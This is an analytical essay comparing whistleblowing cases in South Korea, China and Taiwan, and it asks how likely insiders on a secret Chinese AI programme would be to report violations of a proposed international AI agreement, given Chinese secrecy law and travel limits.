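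Father Kim Seung-hoon revealed the cover-up on 18 May at Myeongdong Cathedral in Seoul, during a mass for the people the army had killed in Gwangju seven years earlier. Gwangju News' *The 1987 June Democratic Struggle* describes how the news angered citizens who already resented Chun's refusal to allow a direct presidential election. Prosecutors arrested more policemen, and Chun replaced several ministers. The national rally that opened the June protests had the cover-up in its title, and within three weeks the government agreed to a direct presidential election. Few whistleblowers anywhere have had more effect than the prison officers, though they did not bring down the dictatorship by themselves.

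The long route kept each person's part small, so Ahn did not have to carry a letter and Han did not have to find a priest. But anyone in the chain could have lost their nerve or been caught, whereas an insider who can telephone a newspaper needs to trust only one stranger. If, to use an invented figure, each of five people had an 80% chance of passing the information on, it would have reached the pulpit only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

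The disclosure also needed a recipient who could withstand the government. Chun's government controlled the courts and told newspapers what to print, but it hesitated to attack the Catholic Church. Asia Business Daily's *That Summer Night in Myeongdong* recounts how someone came to Myeongdong Cathedral on 12 June 1987 to announce that the police would arrest the students sheltering there. Cardinal Kim Sou-hwan replied that they would have to get past him first, then the priests, and then the nuns. The police stayed out. South Korea was a dictatorship, yet it contained an organisation strong enough to receive a disclosure and survive. The Church's importance in this case is a reason to treat regime type as a matter of degree.

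Ahn and Han escaped punishment because the authorities did not identify them. They first named themselves publicly in January 2012, at a ceremony for the 25th anniversary of Park's death (Kim, 2012, *Informants talk about Park's death for 1st time*). By then South Korea had been a democracy for 24 years, so fear of the state is a poor explanation for most of their silence. They may have worried about what former colleagues would think, or may not have wanted the attention.

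### The martial law order of 2024

In December 2024 South Korean officials again exposed a serious abuse by their government, this time in a democracy. Three days after President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly imposed martial law on 3 December, Hong Jang-won, the second-highest official in the National Intelligence Service, told the chair of parliament's intelligence committee that Yoon had ordered the arrest of leading politicians. The targets included the leaders of both main parties and the speaker of parliament, according to The Korea Times (2024).

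Hong seems to have gone to his boss first. The intelligence service denied this in Asia Business Daily's *NIS*, stating that he had told nobody at the agency about any such order for several days. In August 2026 an appeal court convicted the former director, Cho Tae-yong, of lying when he denied that Hong had reported the order to him. 뉴스토마토's *'국회에서 위증 혐의' 조태용…항소심서 '징역 2년6개월'* (2026) reports that the court raised his sentence to two and a half years. Confucian norms would favour reporting to a superior before turning to parliament.

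Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, told parliament's defence committee on 10 December that President Yoon had phoned and ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building. In Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*, Kwak says he judged the order wrong and stopped it without telling the president. He later explained that Yoon had provoked him by claiming that martial law was only a warning and was never meant to cause bloodshed. According to Daum's *Ex-Commander Kwak refutes Yoon's 'warning martial law' claim*, Kwak thought his soldiers' restraint had prevented bloodshed and that Yoon was trying to take the credit. Kwak's loyalty to the soldiers below him in the hierarchy led him to accuse the head of state.

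Hong and Kwak first spoke while Yoon was still in office and in command of the armed forces. They gave their names and went directly to parliament, without having to smuggle out a letter or rely on a sympathetic priest. Hong was later the only witness the Constitutional Court called twice during Yoon's impeachment trial, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korea deputy spy chief at center of 'politician arrest' note* (2025).

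Both have suffered heavily since, though it is hard to say how much of this was because they spoke out. The government replaced Hong within days of martial law. After he testified, the mayor of Daegu, who has the same surname, wrote that it was embarrassing to have such a person in the Hong family. The remark, quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Targeting Hong Jangwon Who Testified About the "Arrest Order"*, uses kinship to shame a man for speaking, much as the cultural explanation would predict. But the mayor belonged to Yoon's party, and partisanship would explain the remark equally well.

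In September 2026 a court sentenced Kwak to nine years in prison for his part in the insurrection. It found that he had taken a leading role in sending troops into parliament, but reduced his sentence because he had cooperated from the start and testified consistently, as 최 (2026) reports in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년"*. Prosecutors had asked for 20 years for both Kwak and another commander, who contested the charges and got 12. Speaking may therefore have shortened Kwak's sentence by about three years, although the two men's roles differed. The prospect of a lighter sentence is also a possible motive for his testimony, other than conscience.

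Hong's case is less settled. In August 2026 a second special prosecutor charged him with helping to carry out martial law by having his staff set up contacts with military counterintelligence and the police. The charge contradicts the first special prosecutor's judgement, according to 최 (2026), in *"홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담"…종합특검, 58명 기소*. The charge may be hard to prove. In a separate case, a court acquitted eight former soldiers because prosecutors had not shown that the defendants intended to subvert the constitution, and 서울신문's *내란 '햄버거 회동' 1심 무더기 무죄…법원 엄격 해석에 종합특검도 난항* (2026) expects the later charges to face the same problem.

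Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026. The Supreme Court ruled in November that the declaration of martial law was an insurrection, and the verdict on Yoon's appeal is due on 26 January 2027 (Newsis, 2026, *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나*). None of this was certain when Hong and Kwak spoke, but they already knew that martial law had failed. Some commanders had discussed the plan with Yoon beforehand, and one wrote down how to seal off parliament a day before the troops went in. None of them exposed the plan publicly in advance, when disclosure would have done the most good. Lee Ji-moon, the former lieutenant who exposed vote-rigging in 1992, had reason to cite the episode as an example of silence.

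### Jiang Yanyong and SARS

In March 2003 a military hospital in Beijing briefed its staff about SARS, a deadly new virus, and told them to keep quiet so that the news would not overshadow an annual political meeting there. *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies at 91* (Feng, 2023) describes Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired surgeon at the briefing, as furious. In early April the health minister told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases, but Jiang knew of about 60 in one military hospital. He put the figures in a signed letter and sent it to two Chinese-language television stations, which did not broadcast it. The letter then reached foreign reporters, and *Time* magazine published the story.

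On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's official count from 37 cases to 339. Jiang's letter and pressure from the World Health Organization for accurate figures both contributed. Some Beijing factory workers whom Shi interviewed at the time defended the secrecy. Jiang belonged to the same culture, but he had seen the numbers and was responsible for patients.

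He felt protected by his military rank, his long membership of the Communist Party, his professional duty and his patriotism, the reporter who received the letter recalls in Jakes's *Prisoner of Conscience*. For nearly a year he seemed to be right, and many people in China treated him as a hero. Then, in February 2004, he wrote to the Party's leaders to condemn the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, when he had treated the wounded. On 1 June he and his wife disappeared. The military held him for about six weeks and then sent him home under an order that, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2004), let him speak only to patients and only about medical matters.

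Feng connects the surveillance that followed Jiang Yanyong until his death in 2023 with his disclosure about SARS. TIME's *The Perils of Candor* suggests that he might have gone unpunished if he had not written the second letter, and the timing supports this. The first letter reached the foreign press, and the second was addressed to China's own leaders. If the route mattered most, the first should have brought the harsher punishment. But the first embarrassed a minister and a mayor whom the leadership could dismiss, while the second accused the Party of a crime it has never admitted. The comparison is imperfect, since the second letter soon circulated abroad as well.

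When Jiang Yanyong died, censors suppressed the news and even his name, according to AP's *Chinese SARS whistleblower Jiang Yanyong dies at 91*. His daughter-in-law told the news agency AFP that she was "not allowed" to attend the funeral, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Doctor who exposed China's 2003 SARS cover-up dies at 91* (2023).

### Li Wenliang's warning to other doctors

Information about the new coronavirus left Wuhan's hospitals by several routes in the last days of 2019. The official route worked at first. A hospital reported three cases to the district disease control authority on 27 December and four more two days later. The city's health commission sent hospitals two internal warnings, and someone leaked them online, according to Caixin Global's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor Inappropriate, Investigator Says* (2020). By making official documents public, the leaker came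 closer to whistleblowing in the usual sense than Li Wenliang did.

Li, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, wrote to a private chat group of former medical classmates on the afternoon of 30 December. He told them about seven patients with a SARS-like illness, shared a test result and a scan, and urged them to protect themselves. He asked them not to spread the message. He was not accusing anyone of a cover-up or trying to reach the public. Other people made his warning public without his consent by posting screenshots that showed his name.

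The police ignored the difference. They announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading false information, and in early January they made Li sign a statement promising to commit no more "law-breaking actions", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Coronavirus* (2020). He went back to work and caught the virus from a patient. He did not publish the police reprimand or speak to journalists until the end of January, when he was in hospital. This disclosure to the press was mainly about how the police had treated him. He died on 7 February.

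Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at the same hospital, had shared the test result that reached Li, and her superiors reprimanded her for it. In March she told a Chinese magazine what had happened. Censors removed the interview within hours, but readers kept reposting it in emoji, Morse code and other disguises. Chinese journalists were willing to publish an insider's account and many readers wanted it, but the state could still make it hard to find.

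A national investigation concluded in March 2020 that Li had meant to warn his colleagues, not to disturb public order. China Daily's *Probe finds reprimand of doctor inappropriate* adds that the law on infectious diseases has strict rules about reporting and verifying outbreaks. The Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to Li's family. Taiwan News reports that a deputy police chief received a demerit and the officer who had reprimanded Li received an admonition. According to China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020), an official commentary released with the findings stressed that Li was a Party member and accused "hostile forces" of using his case to undermine the Party. The leadership cleared Li without conceding that doctors may tell the public about an outbreak on their own authority.

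### Route, timing and price

All these people grew up with norms that supposedly discourage disclosure, but they spoke out anyway. Loyalty even seems to have moved some of them to speak. Kwak defended his soldiers, Li warned his old classmates, and Chang told the BBC that he did not want Chinese people on both sides of the strait to kill each other. Li's case especially counts against the argument that guanxi keeps people quiet, because personal ties gave him both a reason to speak and a way to do it. Such norms may influence whom people tell more than whether they tell anyone.

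Authoritarian rule made a clearer difference to how the information got out.

| Insider | Government at the time | First outside recipient | Delay after learning the secret | When the public learned the insider's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | Authoritarian | CIA | About 17 years | After he had fled |
| Ahn and Han | Authoritarian | Imprisoned dissident, then priests | Up to 4 months | 25 years later |
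| Jiang | Authoritarian | Television stations, then foreign press | About a month | At once |
| Li | Authoritarian | Former classmates | Hours | Within days, against his wishes |
| Hong | Democratic | Parliament | 3 days | At once |
| Kwak | Democratic | Parliament | 7 days | At once |

The cases differ most in who received the disclosures. Insiders under democracy could go to an elected body with the power to act, while under authoritarian rule the disclosures that forced the government to respond went through a foreign government, a foreign magazine or a church. The state could not easily control these bodies, and an insider without access to one would have had little reason to take the risk. Chang had studied in America, and Ahn happened to have a well-connected dissident among his prisoners.

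The delays are harder to interpret. Chang believed in the programme for most of his 17 years, so fear explains only part of his delay. Li spoke without delay because he thought he was talking to friends. The neatest comparison is within South Korea, where the news took up to four months to get out of a prison in 1987 and three days to get out of the intelligence service in 2024. But Hong was far more senior than any of the prison staff, and he spoke after the president's plan had collapsed.

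The punishments these insiders received are a misleading guide to whether disclosure is more dangerous under democracy or dictatorship. In democratic South Korea, Kwak is in prison and Hong is awaiting trial, while Ahn and Han suffered no publicly known punishment under dictatorship. But the South Korean courts convicted Kwak of taking part in an insurrection and counted his disclosure in his favour, whereas the Chinese authorities detained Jiang for what he wrote. Ahn and Han went unpunished because they hid, giving up 25 years of recognition to stay safe, so what they risked is a better measure of the danger under dictatorship than what happened to them.

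China did not punish every disclosure equally. Jiang kept his freedom after exposing a minister but lost it after accusing the Party's leaders of having done wrong in 1989. Li got a reprimand that the state later withdrew. This variation fits the prediction that authoritarian governments deter disclosure more strongly when the wrongdoing is closer to the top. It also makes the two doctors' cases weak evidence about disclosing military secrets. An epidemic visibly harms the public and soon becomes impossible to hide, and a government can blame local officials for mishandling it.

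### Rare individuals

A defender of the cultural explanation can correctly reply that these people are famous because they are exceptional. Many doctors and nurses heard the same briefing as Jiang and obeyed. As with company frauds, a secret that many people know may well come out even if each of them is very reluctant to speak. Suppose 1,000 people decide independently, and Confucian norms silence nine in ten of those who would otherwise speak, cutting each person's chance of disclosure from 1% to 0.1%. The probability of at least one disclosure then falls only from near certainty to 63%.

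The cases therefore refute only the strong claim that such norms make disclosure impossible. They cannot show whether disclosure is rarer in East Asia than elsewhere. That would require a comparison with similar secrets in autocracies without a Confucian inheritance, such as the Soviet Union. It signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to reveal the programme's scale to the West, did so in 1989 after defecting to Britain. Soviet scientists, who had no Confucian upbringing, kept their secret for about as long as Taiwan's scientists kept theirs. Comparing two programmes proves little, but it gives no sign that East Asian insiders are unusually silent about state weapons.

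Those who spoke out also held unusual positions. Jiang was in his seventies and held a high military rank. Hong and Kwak were near the top of their organisations, and both had to think about their own legal defence. Chang had a foreign intelligence service ready to get his family out. Li was the most ordinary of them, and he took the smallest step. A junior engineer with a mortgage and no foreign contacts would face a very different decision, whatever their values.

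The selection also works in the other direction, because some disclosures never become public. An informant who passes secrets to a foreign government and the government that receives them both have strong reasons to keep the disclosure secret. The other Taiwanese who passed on nuclear intelligence have not become well known. Chang said almost nothing in public for nearly 30 years, and if Ahn and Han had stayed away from the ceremony in 2012, they would be missing from the record too.

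## What the evidence implies for staff of a Chinese AI programme

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company or state laboratory discovers that their project is secretly breaking an international agreement on AI. No such agreement exists yet, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, as well as clusters of more than 16 top-end AI chips outside monitored facilities. The engineer might know that a run had passed the limit, or that inspectors did not know about the data centre.

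Many staff would not know even that. Someone who maintains the cooling system or improves one piece of software may not know how large the whole run is, or what the government has told inspectors. Managers can divide up the work so that staff don't find out.

### How the engineer's position differs

An engineer's options for reporting a violation depend largely on who ordered it. A company might break the agreement without Beijing's knowledge, perhaps with help from a provincial government that values the company's taxes and prestige. Local officials under-reported air pollution in this way in the 2010s, until the central government sent its own inspectors. An engineer who exposed such a company would be helping the leadership, and could use the channels through which people in China already make about a million accusations a year. If the leadership ordered the violation, a report made through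 those channels would end up with the people responsible.

The engineer would then have to tell foreigners. Hamada wanted Olympus to behave better, and Jiang Yanyong wanted to protect patients in Beijing, but the engineer would be giving evidence against their own country to its rivals, over a danger that might never materialise. The MIRI draft would allow other countries, as a last resort, to destroy illegal AI hardware by military force, so a truthful report could lead to an attack on the engineer's colleagues. Someone without a Confucian upbringing could also hesitate for these reasons.

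Chang Hsien-yi, who told the CIA about Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme, is the closest precedent. But he was informing the country that protected Taiwan, while a Chinese engineer would probably be informing China's main rival.

### Secrecy law and limits on travel

Chinese criminal law punishes a disclosure much more severely if it goes to a foreigner.

| Offence | Usual sentence in serious cases | Maximum |
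|---|---|---|
| Leaking state secrets | Up to 3 years | 7 years |
| Supplying state secrets or intelligence to people or organisations abroad | 5 to 10 years | Death |
| Espionage, such as accepting tasks from a foreign spy agency | 10 years to life | Death |

An engineer who gave evidence to a foreign newspaper or a treaty inspector could be charged with supplying secrets abroad, even without any contact with a spy. In 2005 a court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years for emailing an overseas website the authorities' instructions for covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. The death penalty requires especially serious harm to the state, which a court might well find if the leadership considered the AI programme vital.

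China's revised state secrets law took effect on 1 May 2024. It covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Staff with access to secrets need permission to go abroad, and for a set period after leaving the job they face restrictions on travel and new employment. The revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", a vaguer category of information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. The law makes no exception for secrets that conceal a treaty violation.

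Chinese courts have sentenced technical staff to death for selling secrets. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced a death sentence for a former assistant engineer at a research institute, surnamed Liu. According to the ministry, he copied secret files before resigning, lost money on investments and then sold the files to foreign intelligence agencies. In 2016 state television reported a death sentence for Huang Yu, a computer technician who had sold about 150,000 secret documents.

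Both men acted for money, so their cases don't show how a court would treat someone who acted from conscience. The ministry also chooses which cases to publicise, and it has most reason to choose frightening ones. People outside the system therefore know how severe the punishment can be, but not how likely it is, because they don't know how many people leak secrets and go unpunished.

Leaving China before reporting wrongdoing has become harder. Since the start of 2026, China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report that InternetUA (2026) summarises. By late September, officials had told some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel, even for short trips.

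New Chinese border rules took effect on 15 September. The authorities can now stop citizens from leaving if they have endangered industrial or technological security by breaking technology export rules, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). They can also bar citizens who committed national security crimes abroad from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. The internet regulator said people with legitimate reasons to travel were not the target. Even so, *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident who began to worry when warnings about the date filled his social media.

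China seems to have introduced these limits mainly to stop foreign companies from acquiring its engineers and technology, but they would also make it harder for a whistleblower to leave. Some Chinese AI executives would now need the government's permission for a family holiday like the one that got Chang's wife and children out of Taiwan. Junior engineers without access to state secrets may find it easier to travel, but they are less likely to know that their country is cheating.

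### The anonymous post about Huawei

*INSIDE AI #16* (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025) recounts a long accusation that a self-described Huawei employee published in July 2025 about the company's Pangu AI models. The writer alleged that a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken other companies' trained models and presented them as its own work, first Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and later DeepSeek-V3. The writer had also heard from colleagues that the team deliberately trained on dirty data to remove traces of Qwen.

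The post appeared in Chinese on GitHub, Microsoft's software-sharing site. Chinese censors can block the whole site, but they can't delete individual pages themselves, and many Chinese programmers depend on it.

The research group HonestAGI had compared the internal parameters of Huawei's Pangu Pro model with those of a Qwen model. It found a correlation of 0.927, while similar models usually show no more than 0.7. Huawei denied having built Pangu Pro by further training another company's model, but acknowledged using open-source code, which it called common practice. No court or regulator seems to have tested the writer's claims since then, and the writer appears to have remained anonymous.

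If the writer was genuine, a Chinese AI employee publicly accused one of the country's most admired companies, so loyalty to an employer does not always keep such people silent. Professional pride seems to have prompted the post. The writer described another team that had struggled to train two large models from scratch on Huawei's own chips, complained of a double standard in access to computing power, and hoped that Huawei's chips would one day match those of the American company Nvidia.

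Someone with that kind of pride in Chinese technology might well keep quiet about a secret state programme. The post embarrassed a company, and if it was true, two other Chinese companies were the victims. It did not accuse the state or help a foreign government.

Outsiders could also check part of the story because Huawei had released the model. They could not do this if a state kept its model and data centre secret. An anonymous post about such a programme would be hard to distinguish from a rumour or a foreign government's invention. To be believed, the engineer would probably have to supply documents or a name, and either would increase the risk of arrest.

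### What verification proposals assume about insiders

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements disagree about how much insiders could contribute. In their early list of methods, Wasil and colleagues proposed regular face-to-face interviews in case a government blocks its employees from contacting inspectors. They expected a cheating government to respond with secrecy and small teams.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more confident in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and thought countries could set them up within a year. They assumed guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. An engineer in China would have to find such a channel, trust it and use it without attracting attention, and asylum would help only after the engineer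 had left the country.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblowing among six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, unlike monitoring devices in or around AI chips, but the paper calls its effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The paper also shows how whistleblowing could support other methods, such as satellite monitoring. A state that hid a data centre from satellites by building it under water might have to hire one of the few companies with the necessary experience, and that company's staff could then report it.

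*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, gives the most pessimistic assessment. It describes a hypothetical scheme in which a government designates people who are certain to know whether it is complying. Each of them regularly travels to a neutral facility, where they can report a violation in private. To protect other secrets, each person might answer only yes or no, and the facility would combine the answers before either side saw them.

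Harack and colleagues argue that a government could still defeat the scheme. It could give the forbidden work to people outside the designated group, choose loyal staff, or threaten their families. It could also convince staff that it would identify whoever said yes, or punish everyone. They therefore assume that whistleblower programmes can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects.

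The evidence on China mostly supports the pessimists. The government already controls some AI specialists' travel and can put pressure on their relatives. Chang's case is a partial counterexample, but a treaty organisation could hardly arrange an escape like his for everyone.

### Who speaks, and by which route

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what whistleblowers did in 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. Where information was missing, the paper gives a range or a minimum.

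| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| Whistleblower had a moral motive, among others | At least 87% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Social pressure was a deterrent | 47–77% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |

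Most of these whistleblowers were insiders in middle or senior positions at large organisations, with an average age of 45. A senior engineer on a secret AI programme would fit that description. But half of the whistleblowers reported internally first, and an engineer who did the same would alert the programme's managers before any outsider knew. Someone who wanted to reach inspectors safely would have to skip internal reporting, even though Confucian norms favour it.

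Thomas Tamm, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, three of the four people who sought anonymity, were Americans who gave their government's secrets to the press. The authorities identified and imprisoned Manning and Winner. So even in a democracy, people who disclose state secrets have reason to conceal their identity and often fail to.

The sample contains nobody who stayed silent, 73% of its cases are American, and anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous enough for such lists. The findings therefore can't be used to estimate how often Chinese insiders would speak up. However, social pressure was a deterrent in about half of the cases or more, although few of the whistleblowers came from a Confucian society. If Chinese engineers said they feared their colleagues' disapproval, that alone would not show that Confucian culture was responsible.

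Money played a part in at least 27% of the cases, though only four whistleblowers used procedures that could have paid them a reward. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine, as American financial regulators do. When a state breaks a treaty, there may be no fine to share, so another government or an international body would have to pay the whistleblower. Chinese prosecutors could then use the payment as evidence of spying.

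### An estimate for 500 insiders

The calculation for company frauds also works for a secret AI programme. If 500 people know about a violation and each independently has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it while the programme lasts, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. These inputs are illustrative, because no study has measured either number. The table shows how the result changes with other values.

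| Chance that each insider discloses | 500 insiders | 200 insiders | 50 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 18% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

If fear or loyalty halved each person's willingness, the chance of a disclosure among 500 insiders would fall from 39% to 22%. Dividing willingness by ten would cut the chance to 5%. A government could also cut it to 5% by letting only 50 people know about the violation.

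Published lists of contributors roughly indicate how many people a large AI project needs. Scher and colleagues counted 199 names for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. American projects have had longer lists. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for GPT-4, excluding staff at OpenAI's partner Microsoft, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists probably omit many people who build and maintain data centres or work for suppliers. A total of 500 is therefore plausible for everyone involved in a Chinese project, but perhaps too high for those who would understand that the project broke an agreement.

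The number could also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require these systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could remove that behaviour, but the people who did so would then know about the violation and could report it themselves.

The estimate also assumes that insiders decide independently, and they probably wouldn't. The same security office would vet all of them, and one arrest could frighten the rest. Suppose that in nine programmes out of ten the vetting ensures that nobody would speak, while in the tenth each of the 500 insiders has a 1% chance of speaking. The average chance per person is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one disclosure falls from 39% to about 10%. Insiders can also encourage each other, as the prison officers and activists who exposed the cover-up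 of Park Jong-chul's death did, but secret programmes try to prevent the trust this requires.

Silence from insiders should not reassure a foreign government much. For example, a government might think there is a 20% chance that China is cheating, and then no insider comes forward. If a violation would have produced a report 39% of the time, the silence should lower the government's estimate to about 13%. If a violation would have produced a report only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 19%.

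### Fear of the state or loyalty to it

One way to weigh the two explanations is to use the model of an insider's decision, which compares the expected good with the social harm and the expected punishment. In the invented example below, the engineer values stopping the programme at 1,000, thinks a report has a 10% chance of stopping it, and expects no reward. The punishment has a severity of 1,000.

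| Situation | Expected good | Social harm | Expected punishment | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of punishment | 100 | 35 | 300 | No |
| The same, with no social harm | 100 | 0 | 300 | No |
| A safe way out cuts the chance of punishment to 5% | 100 | 35 | 50 | Yes |
| The same way out, but reporting feels like treason | 100 | 60 | 50 | No |

With these values, fear alone would keep the engineer silent even if every social pressure were removed. This is the main argument that deterrence matters more than social pressure. Losing a job in Tokyo or Seoul is a serious harm, but an engineer can recover from it, whereas execution or decades in prison would be far worse. Oelrich's survey adds some support, since fear seemed to matter more in real decisions about reporting than in imagined ones.

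Loyalty could prevent a report earlier, when the engineer judges whether anything is wrong. Like the students who trained for Taiwan's nuclear programme, a Chinese engineer might see nothing wrong, perhaps believing that the Americans are cheating too, or that China would be defenceless without the programme. Such an engineer would see no good in stopping it, and so would have no wish to report it even if reporting were perfectly safe. Programme managers can also recruit people with these views, which would make loyalty more common in the programme than in the population.

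Israeli hostility to Vanunu and the silence of Soviet weapons scientists suggest that this kind of loyalty comes more from patriotism than from Confucian norms. Guanxi might make an engineer reluctant to endanger a close colleague or former teacher on the project, but such ties could also give the engineer someone to confide in, as they did for Li Wenliang.

Fear therefore seems more likely to stop an engineer who wants to report, while patriotism seems to have more influence on whether the engineer wants to. Former staff who have settled abroad with their close relatives would offer a partial test, because they have less to fear from the Chinese state. If they disclosed secrets much more often than staff at home, fear would better explain the silence of those at home. If they stayed silent too, loyalty would look more important, although fear could still play a part because many would have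 parents or friends in China.

### What a treaty clause could change

The MIRI draft's clause on whistleblowers would forbid governments to prosecute or imprison them or restrict their movement, and would cancel any contract that required their silence. Protection would extend to family members and close associates. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and member states would offer them asylum and safe passage. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from their own government. They left out financial rewards, which they thought might look like paying citizens to defect.

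An engineer would have good reason to doubt these promises. If the leadership is already secretly breaking the treaty's main terms, a clause about whistleblowers will not restrain it much, and Chinese courts are not independent enough to enforce one against it. Foreign governments might not even notice a breach. China already restricts travel by AI specialists for other reasons, so an engineer barred from leaving would not stand out.

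Other parts of the draft could make reporting more dangerous or less useful. The treaty's technical body would have to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it would also have to give China and the United States all the information it received. Chinese officials could therefore read what a report said, though not who sent it. As in Chang's case, the details might be enough to identify the source, especially if the engineer described a single room in a data centre.

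Inspections are another weakness. The draft requires a consensus of the treaty's executive council before inspectors can visit a suspected site, and China would sit on that council and could veto an inspection of its own data centre. The United States could still act on the evidence alone, but then the engineer would in effect be helping a rival power rather than an international body.

A clause would be more useful if it changed Chinese law in advance. In 1993 the physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every country to make reporting violations a legal right and duty of its citizens. If China passed such a law for AI and its leaders publicly endorsed it, an engineer could see reporting as helping the country keep its word. That would reduce the social harm of reporting, and it would help most when a company or local government was deceiving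 the national leadership, which would then want the information.

Regular interviews abroad for all designated staff could also reduce the risk to any one of them, since a trip would not single anyone out. If China refused to let them go, other governments would see that it was breaking the agreement. To cheat, China would have to keep the forbidden work away from the people who travel and give it to a small, separate team that it trusted completely. Using such a team could slow the project even if nobody ever reported it.
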